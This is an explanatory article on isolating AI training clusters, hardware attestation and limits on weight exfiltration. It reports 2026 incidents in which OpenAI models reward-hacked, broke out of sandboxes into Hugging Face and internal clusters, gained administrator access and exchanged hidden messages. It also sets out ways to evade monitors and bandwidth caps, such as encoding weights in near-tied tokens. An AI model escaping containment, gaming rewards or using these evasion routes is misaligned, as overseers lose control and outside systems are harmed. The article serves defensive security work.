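# Isolation and Hardware Attestation of AI Training Clusters

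## What is being isolated, and from whom

Isolating an AI training cluster means separating the computers a developer uses to train a model from outside networks, from other customers of the same data centre, and from most of the developer's own staff. Hardware attestation is a related technique in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, so that someone who cannot inspect the machine can check what it runs. Both are older than large AI models. Intelligence agencies have kept classified computers off public networks for decades, and most office laptops contain a chip that can attest to how the laptop started up.

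Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Anyone who steals a copy of the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

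### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators, chips that multiply large tables of numbers at high speed, do most of the computation in training. They are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own kinds. Host CPUs are ordinary processors that run the operating system, load data and start jobs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a current machine with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. NVIDIA's NVLink connections join every GPU in the rack to every other at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. Other machines have only eight GPUs in such a group. On the eight-GPU design in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), any calculation that needs more than eight GPUs must use the network between machines.

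That network is slower. In NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud companies, each GB300 GPU has one 800-gigabit port on it, about a ninth of what NVLink carries in each direction. The largest clusters do not fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes one whose network spans several neighbouring data centres, with delays between buildings about thirty times those within a rack. Isolating such a cluster requires protecting the cables between the buildings too. Defenders also cannot simply monitor the traffic, because accelerator networks lack the inspection points on which conventional security standards rely, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

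Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers can use to restart a run after a failure. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, so an attacker could steal weights long before training ends.

Finally, the management network connects to a small controller on each machine. Administrators can use the controller to change settings or replace firmware, the hardware's low-level software, even when the machine is switched off. An intruder who takes over the controllers can do the same. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and developed nine working exploits.

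A one-terabyte model could leave through any of these parts within hours. The storage system of a 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) can write that much in four seconds. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the design guide for its SuperPOD clusters, recommends at least two 100-gigabit links to the customer's own network, which could carry the model out in 40 seconds. The management port on a GB300 tray runs at one gigabit per second and would take a little over two hours. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, counts the management network as a separate exit, alongside the main network and covert channels.

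Several groups of people also have access to the cluster. The developer's researchers start jobs and read results, administrators hold wider powers, and suppliers' technicians replace parts. Often a cloud provider owns the building and the machines, and the developer is a tenant, perhaps one of several. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that an attacker in one tenant's virtual machine may break out into the physical computer running it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on the draft, explains that the draft treats security in such shared buildings as a joint responsibility of the operators and others. Neither the developer nor the cloud provider can secure the cluster alone, and each has to treat the other's employees as a possible threat.

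### What each phase needs from outside

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Once the data and software are inside the cluster, the calculation needs almost nothing from the internet. A developer still has to isolate the cluster deliberately, since NVIDIA's standard design includes an uplink to software registries, code repositories and data sources. Most of the remaining contact is with engineers. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Engineers therefore need to read logs and restart jobs at any hour, preferably remotely.

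In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the task is to write software, the cluster must run the model's code before any human has read it. Developers confine such code to a sandbox, a restricted virtual computer. But many tasks also require tools, such as a published code package or a web search. A developer can host a copy of a software repository inside the cluster, but copying the live web is much harder. Any outside connection that the developer allows instead gives the model's code a path out of the cluster, of a kind that pretraining never required.

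Evaluation, in which the developer tests what a model can do, also requires running code the model writes, sometimes at greater risk. A test of hacking skill, for example, requires machines to attack, and the sandbox has to contain the model while it tries to break into them.

Serving the finished model is not training, but it uses the same weights and has to answer users. Guo and Tomlinson place a gateway between the users and the model to route requests, limit their rate and filter content. A service with online users cannot be cut off from every outside network. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on the highest level of protection, left open in her talk *Security* whether a developer could keep serving users at that level.

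A developer might respond by pretraining in a nearly closed cluster and moving the model to a more open one for the later phases. This protects the long pretraining run from interference. It does less for secrecy, because the weights move too and a thief can wait to steal them from the more open cluster. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one route to theft.

### Three aims

Isolation is usually meant to keep a model's weights secret, along with the methods that produced them. Weights can take up a terabyte, which nobody could memorise, but a training method may fit into a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' warnings that an important method could leak through an overheard phone call. A limit on outbound data protects weights well, because a terabyte takes about three months to leave at one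 megabit per second. The same limit would let a stolen method through almost at once, and it does nothing to stop poisoned training data from coming in.

Poisoned data threatens a separate aim, integrity, which means that the run proceeds as the developer intended and nobody alters the data, code or weights. Thiergart argues that the motive for sabotage grows as rivals catch up, since a state with nothing left to steal may still want to slow its competitor. To protect integrity, a developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved data file and check the files against those fingerprints before training. This check will detect a poisoned document added after approval, but it will not detect theft of the weights, because copying them does not alter any files.

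Containment aims to keep the model itself from acting outside its environment. Thiergart proposes treating capable models as a new type of insider threat, and she thinks strong containment would delay a superhuman system rather than hold it indefinitely. A sandbox without a network connection helps contain a model because code inside it has no ordinary way to contact another computer. But an administrator with access to the storage system can still steal the weights.

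### Separation, measurement and attestation

Physical separation means separate machines, cables and rooms, so that no electronic path leads outside. Logical separation means that software, permissions and encryption divide users or data on shared equipment. Real clusters mix the two. NVIDIA's GB200 SuperPOD has five networks on four sets of physical equipment. NVLink and the network between racks each have their own equipment. Storage and everyday management traffic share Ethernet switches, and software settings keep them apart. The network for the machine controllers has its own small switches but joins the shared ones higher up. In the newer Rubin generation, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, storage, everyday management and machine-controller traffic are again segments of one Ethernet fabric. An intruder who controlled the shared switches could undo this kind of separation through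 software alone.

The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* has physically separate networks for computation, storage and management. Its operators wanted to stop the three kinds of traffic from slowing each other down. Separating networks inside a cluster does not isolate it from the outside world, since one of them can still be connected to the internet. Only an air gap, meaning that a system has no network connection to outside networks, prevents this. People must still carry data into an air-gapped system and results out, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a route of attack.

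None of this helps a developer who distrusts the company that runs the machines. Chip makers offer such developers trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The developer then has to verify remotely that the TEE on the operator's machine is genuine.

The check starts from a root of trust, a secret key and start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. When the device starts, this code takes a measurement of the next piece of software before running it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The next piece measures the one after it, and so on up the chain. Attestation is a statement, signed by a hardware key, that reports the device's identity and these measurements. The party that makes the claim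 is the prover and the party that checks it is the verifier. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can supply such statements about themselves. In outline, an exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the prover a fresh random number, so that the prover cannot answer with an old report.
2. The prover's device gathers the measurements that it recorded while loading its firmware, software and settings.
3. The device signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that should never leave the hardware.
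4. The prover returns the signed report, together with certificates that trace the key back to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with a list of values it accepts. If all of them match, it may release something valuable, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid report shows that a device has a genuine key and loaded software with particular hashes. That software may still contain a flaw, and a measurement taken at start-up cannot show whether an intruder changed the program while it was running. The verifier also needs to know which hashes to accept, which is a problem if the prover treats its software as a trade secret. And an attacker who extracts the signing key from the chip can sign false reports.

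### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much of this apparatus a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. The common vocabulary for describing those attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards stealing weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and bribery to military takeover. With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and they defined five corresponding Security Levels. A defence against a particular attack usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack.

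| Security Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Upper bound on a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access |
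| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. If she was right, many of them had not reached SL3, and SL2 does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

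The scale also measures only one of the three aims. RAND analyzed only the theft of weights, not the poisoning of training data, so a cluster could meet the SL4 benchmark and still train a sabotaged model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to methods in 2026, with 44 attack vectors, and say a developer might reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its methods. A model acting as an adversary fits none of the five classes, because the developer has already put it inside the cluster and it needs no budget or break-in.

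RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Nearly all of them favoured confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect weights while a model runs, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. The experts argued heatedly over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits were an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm ordinary work.

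## Cloud separation and outbound bandwidth limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company isolated its research computers inside Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, at that time. It omits details of the detection systems, which OpenAI kept secret. Nearly all of the isolation was logical, built from identity checks, permissions and network rules.

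### OpenAI's research environment in 2024

OpenAI based its logins on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which assesses the risk of each new session and detects unusual sign-ins. This may stop a thief who tries a researcher's password from an unfamiliar computer. The service offers little protection against Microsoft, which runs it, or against account administrators, who can create new accounts or reset old ones.

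After logging in, researchers start jobs through Kubernetes, software that distributes work over many machines. Each user's role limits what they can do, so an intruder in one researcher's account cannot automatically reach another team's jobs. An admission controller also checks every job before it starts and rejects any configured with forbidden privileges or network access. Jobs on one machine usually share its operating system, so a job with too many privileges could take over the whole machine. For riskier tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, a layer of software between the program and the operating system. But a cluster administrator can widen a role or relax the admission rules, and the cloud provider controls the physical machine.

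Network rules blocked outgoing connections except to destinations on an approved list. OpenAI kept the list short by reaching many services over private links that avoid the internet. Malicious software in a training job could not send files directly to its author's server, but it could still send them to an approved destination. For example, an attacker with an account at an approved code-hosting site could collect them there. OpenAI therefore had to trust whoever maintained the list and every service on it.

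Passwords and cryptographic keys were stored in key management services, which release them only to authorised users and jobs. An intruder who copies the source code should find no working passwords in it. However, a hijacked job receives the same keys as a legitimate one, and the operator of the key service must still be trusted.

OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to control access to the storage that held model weights. An employee requested access, more than one person had to approve, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles that would cover each request, and people checked the suggestions. A single bribed researcher could not open the storage, but colluding approvers could, and perhaps the people who wrote the approval policies could too.

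The last layer covered the automated pipelines that build and install software. An attacker who controls one can put malicious code on many machines at once. OpenAI restricted who could start or change the pipelines and required several people to approve code before deployment, though this approval relies on reviewers noticing a well-disguised flaw. It also enforced the expected configuration automatically, usually several times a day, which would undo the change if an engineer had quietly loosened a network rule by hand. OpenAI allowed exceptions where research needed them, if other controls compensated.

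None of these layers would stop a determined administrator at the cloud provider. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem a month earlier in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which argues that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians must not be able to reach the weights. It proposes GPUs that can attest to their identity and receive the weights in encrypted form, but calls the technology nascent.

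OpenAI also explained there why it did not disconnect everything. Model weights are useful only on machines that users or researchers can reach, whereas the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep it offline. OpenAI considered "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible isolation, in which AI systems can work while separated from the internet. It conceded that such isolation would not suit internet-facing tools.

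In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after what the company described as targeting by Chinese rivals. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* lists fingerprint readers at the offices, stronger physical security in the data centres, and computers cut off from the wider internet unless someone approves an external connection. A computer with approved connections is not strictly air-gapped. OpenAI had already blocked outgoing connections by default in its research environment a year earlier, so it may only have extended an existing rule to more machines.

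Restricting information by project was a clearer change from the 2024 outline. Under what OpenAI called "information tenting", fewer employees could learn about a sensitive algorithm or product, and they could discuss it only in certain places. This protects training methods, which an employee can remember and take to a competitor. Wilkins notes that Meta was then trying to hire OpenAI's developers with very large bonuses. The policy does not stop employees who were given access from leaving with what they know.

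### Anthropic's limit on outgoing data

Anthropic was meanwhile trying a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure on which RAND's experts had disagreed. It announced the cap in May 2025 with ASL-3, a set of safeguards it activated for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes controls much like OpenAI's. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

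The cap relies on the size of the weights, because any attempt to move them out quickly produces unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic called its controls preliminary and gave no figure for the rate. It expected the limits to eventually become so low that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. Anthropic said the work had already helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

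The following figures are illustrative and do not describe either company's settings. Transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the rate, and one terabyte is eight trillion bits. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

| Outbound rate | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 16 Mbit/s | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
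| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

A tight cap on outbound bandwidth suits training better than serving. A service that sends users a million tokens a second, at two bytes each, needs 16 Mbit/s. A thief who could fill that whole connection with stolen data would have the weights in under six days. A pretraining cluster sends out little besides logs and results, so its cap could be far lower. A draft standard for SL5 puts bandwidth limits on the inner zone that holds the weights.

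A training cluster still has to release its finished model, and at 10 Mbit/s the developer's own transfer to the serving machines would also take nine days. The developer will want a faster approved route, which a thief will also look for. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining work in 2025.

### Ways around the limit

Compressing the weights is the easiest way to weaken an outbound bandwidth cap. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding it to four bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size while usually leaving a usable model. If a cap is low enough that sending out a one-terabyte model would take two and a half years, sending out the compressed version would take less than eight months.

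The cap also has to apply to the total traffic through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own allowance of 100 kbit/s, together they could send 1 Gbit/s, which is enough to send the terabyte in 2.2 hours.

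Outbound bandwidth limits do not stop a person from carrying data out on a storage drive. Anthropic has procedures for destroying storage media, and in 2024 OpenAI proposed a ban on taking data-bearing devices in or out of data centres. Small files can also still leave over the network, since ten kilobytes of notes on a training method pass through a 100 kbit/s connection in less than a second.

Some attackers can use a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks before Anthropic found out in April 2026. They took no weights, so a bandwidth cap would not have detected the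 access. A cap also does not contain a model that acts through an ordinary connection, as happened in the 2026 incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfigured third-party test environment.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but excludes states that specifically target the company. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone with standing access to systems that process weights or the right to request temporary access. ASL-3 is therefore less strict on this point than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to withstand an employee with real access. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including logical separation and protection against insiders.

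### Checking a model's answers for stolen data

An attacker inside a serving system can also leak weights through the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A compromised server could instead choose between two plausible words according to the next bit of the weights file, writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Users would see normal text, but an accomplice who sent the prompt could recover the bits. Traffic would stay at its usual level, so a bandwidth cap high enough for normal service would not stop the leak.

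Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a check based on the random seed, the number from which the server generates its random choices. Given the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should produce the same tokens again. Their system logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. Checking an answer is several times more efficient than generating it, because the trusted server can process the recorded answer in one pass instead of token by token.

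Honest servers do not always reproduce their answers exactly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were uncertain in this way. The checking server therefore estimates how likely rounding alone was to produce each token under the recorded seed. It marks an unlikely token as suspicious if the model ranked it near the top, and as dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

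This limits leakage under any hiding scheme. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some position, an attacker can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Rinberg and colleagues measured the total over answers to 500 prompts from four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which slows theft by a factor of at least 200. If a service sends a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the earlier example, 16 Mbit/s of answers would leave the thief at most 80 kbit/s, and stealing the terabyte would take just over three years. In principle, this check could protect a busy service about as well as a 100 kbit/s cap protects a training cluster.

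That protection holds only if the checking server and its logs are trustworthy, the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and there is no other way to get data out, such as timing signals or physical theft. An attacker might also find prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do.

False alarms are a practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below one in a hundred in their abstract but one in ten thousand in their list of contributions. If these rates are per token, a service that sends a million tokens a second and checks all of them would wrongly flag up to 10,000 tokens a second at the first rate and 100 at the second. They left open how a security team should combine the flags into an alarm.

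Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, supply a rule for this. Their monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch wider than a chosen threshold, which rounding would rarely cause, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ, fixed before the answer arrives, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. On honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The monitor averages the scores for seven thresholds and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality limits the chance that honest traffic ever reaches that level to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the chance that *q* is misjudged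 brings the overall limit to 1%.

The tests of the monitor covered four models, with 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers in each condition. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A simpler rule, which raised the alarm at the first dangerous token, missed all of these attacks and raised a false alarm on every honest stream.

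An attacker who knows the seed did much better, hiding data only where two tokens are nearly tied. This attacker matters because Rinberg and colleagues assume that an outside accomplice may choose the seed. The monitor caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers, even at 0.030. Honest mismatches are more common on the second model, which makes the attack harder to detect. At 0.030 bits per token and a million tokens a second, moving a terabyte would still take more than eight years, but a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. The guarantee against false alarms also no longer holds if the model, the serving software or the mix of prompts changes, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues advise recalibrating for each deployment.

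### Anthropic's plans in 2026

Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks live answers, though initially for a different purpose. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan to tie each output to a particular set of weights, so that an attacker could not secretly replace or modify a model after training. In October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) that the prototype ran on production traffic and that the company had begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had exposed one harmless fault.

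The prototype's ability to catch stolen data hidden in the answers depends on whether it checks how the words were sampled. A compromised server can hide data by choosing between two plausible words while still running the right weights. Rinberg and colleagues therefore object to methods that compare only a model's internal calculations, because those methods do not establish that honest sampling produced the text. Anthropic does not specify in the roadmap whether its prototype also checks the sampling.

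The 2025 report presented bandwidth limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that became necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security, to find out how much these conditions would reduce productivity. By May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had given physical security less attention. It had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run inference (serving finished models) in isolated environments soon.

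## Training without internet access, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic built their earlier controls mainly to keep people from stealing weights, but in 2026 they also had to keep their own models from breaking into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration during training, gained limited access to the internet and questioned a public chatbot.

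### Why the models looked for a way out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July incident largely to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a method its developers did not intend. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents (models working through long tasks with software tools) were supposed to work alone but found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days, with no gain in score, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found the answer.

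Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident, attempts to inspect the network and search for hidden files became more frequent, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced them. A model may therefore get out through a gap in a training cluster's isolation, and training may then teach it to look for other gaps.

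By July 19 the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That access gave them powers that the company's 2024 design reserved for trusted staff, and it is enough to loosen the design's limits on roles and jobs.

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards that surround its public models, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI restored ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A research cluster therefore has to contain models when they are least restrained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

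Better monitoring might have stopped the July attack early. OpenAI had programs that scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had seen an agent use forbidden internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that exposed the intrusion. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

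### OpenAI's August requirements

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then allowed workloads back one at a time, under conditions set out in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). The strictest conditions applied to all hacking-related work and to Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework.

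OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for software that an attacker could take over through a model's output. For example, a scoring program may have to open files that the model produced. If one of those files exploits a flaw in the scoring program, the model's code could run in that program, outside its original sandbox.

The rule for networks was that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. If a sandbox can contact a service that can contact the internet, an agent that takes over the service can reach the internet. If a separately managed filter stands between the service and the internet, the agent has to defeat the filter too. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. Barriers that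 run the same software or are controlled by the same administrator account can fail together, in which case the second adds little protection.

OpenAI also removed shared services that it considered vulnerable. These services are convenient for researchers, but an agent that takes one over may reach every sandbox that uses it, and supposedly separate agents can exchange messages through it. OpenAI also had to reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds all the time. An agent that steals a login gains less if somebody must approve the login's special permissions before they take effect. In 2024, OpenAI had applied this principle to employees' access to stored weights.

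OpenAI began to automate its security tests, using its own models to attack the boundaries continuously in simulation. Researchers change their training environments all the time, so a boundary that passed a test in August might have a hole by September.

Monitoring was meant to catch what the barriers missed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being watched, so a workload that uses 1,000 GPUs to generate text would need about 200 more for its monitors.

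These measures delayed research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, having held it until the new requirements were in place.

### The failure on September 20

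The September incident came about three weeks later. By then, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had removed live internet access from frontier training and given its models a stored copy of the web instead. The model still got out, apparently because of a single configuration error, although the August network rule was supposed to prevent one fault from opening a path. In August the company had said only that it had started to implement its requirements, so the incident may be due to incomplete work rather than a flaw in the rule.

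Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) gives a timeline from OpenAI's September 25 report. The monitoring system detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon after. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection met OpenAI's August targets. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, however, the response was far too slow, because staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run.

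A bandwidth cap would have protected the weights during that delay. At 100 kbit/s, about 112 megabytes could have left in two and a half hours, roughly 1/9,000 of a one-terabyte model. The whole model could have left in that time at one gigabit per second. A cap might not stop the transfer of a stolen password or a harmful command, which may take only a few hundred bytes.

OpenAI paused frontier training, added blocks in two independent layers, and decided not to resume training that model. IT之家's *OpenAI 为前沿 AI 训练 / 评估开启“断网闭关”模式* lists improved detection and automatic stopping among the other changes made before reinforcement learning restarted on October 1. Automatic stopping matters because an agent can take thousands of actions while a person decides what an alert means. False alarms also interrupt legitimate research, so a developer has to choose how many lost runs to accept.

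### A stored copy of the web

On October 23, OpenAI described the full arrangement, in which frontier training and most evaluation take place without the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but use them inside a closed environment. They may communicate only with authorised agents.

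Web tasks run in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved pages. An agent's searches return results from the index, and any page it opens is the stored copy, so it can practise browsing without affecting a real site. Fingerprints can reveal changes made to a page after OpenAI saved it, but not harmful instructions it already contained.

Saved copies cannot replace everything on the live web. A saved shop page will not accept an order, and a saved news site goes out of date. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), OpenAI also uses simulated online environments. Someone has to build each one and keep it realistic. In IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI concedes that live access is useful for teaching web skills but argues that it also gives a capable, misaligned agent a way to affect systems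 beyond the company's control.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists several barriers around the offline training environment, from the innermost to the outermost. A sandbox restricts what the model's code may do. A virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, separates the workload from the physical machine. Network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

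In October the cluster still had some outside connections, although the last phrase sounds like an air gap. Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Engineers use metrics to see whether a run is making progress. Logs record what agents did, and authentication checks who is logging in. Each connection carries little data compared with ordinary web access, but an agent could still attack it.

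OpenAI plans to keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. In its November 18 post, OpenAI still considered training without live internet the responsible approach. It had concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so by then it was also monitoring frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company.

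### Testing the barriers with other models

OpenAI red-teamed the arrangement by having teams of AI agents attack it to look for weaknesses. The agents ran on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills and used what Business Standard describes as vast computing power. Diario TI reports that they worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and received its code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

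They found weaknesses at three kinds of boundary, including zero-days, flaws that the software's makers had not known about.

| Weakness | Boundary it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from virtual machines | Between a task and the computer running it | OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual-machine products |
| Limited internet access through supporting services | Between the cluster and outside networks | Software patches, tighter network rules and reports to vendors |
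| Hidden communication through shared processor hardware | Between agents working on separate tasks | New monitoring checks for agents that try to collaborate |

The second row lists the services OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI had already reduced its outside connections after July, so these were the ones it had judged necessary. In the post that Business Standard quotes, OpenAI admits that "almost every one of these services" had flaws through which the agents could reach the internet to some extent.

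Other organisations use some of the same faulty software. Diario TI mentions a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program, that affects the widely used web software Node.js, Bun and Envoy. OpenAI contributed fixes to open-source projects, so its tests may have made other companies' systems safer too.

Hidden communication through a processor is harder to fix. Programs on the same chip share some of its parts, so one program can measure the effects of another's activity. Giving every task its own processor would remove that channel but leave much expensive hardware idle. The monitoring checks cost less, but they have to detect the communication when it happens.

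In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that a monitor would detect. On September 20 the monitor detected the model's connection, and the model stayed connected for more than two hours.

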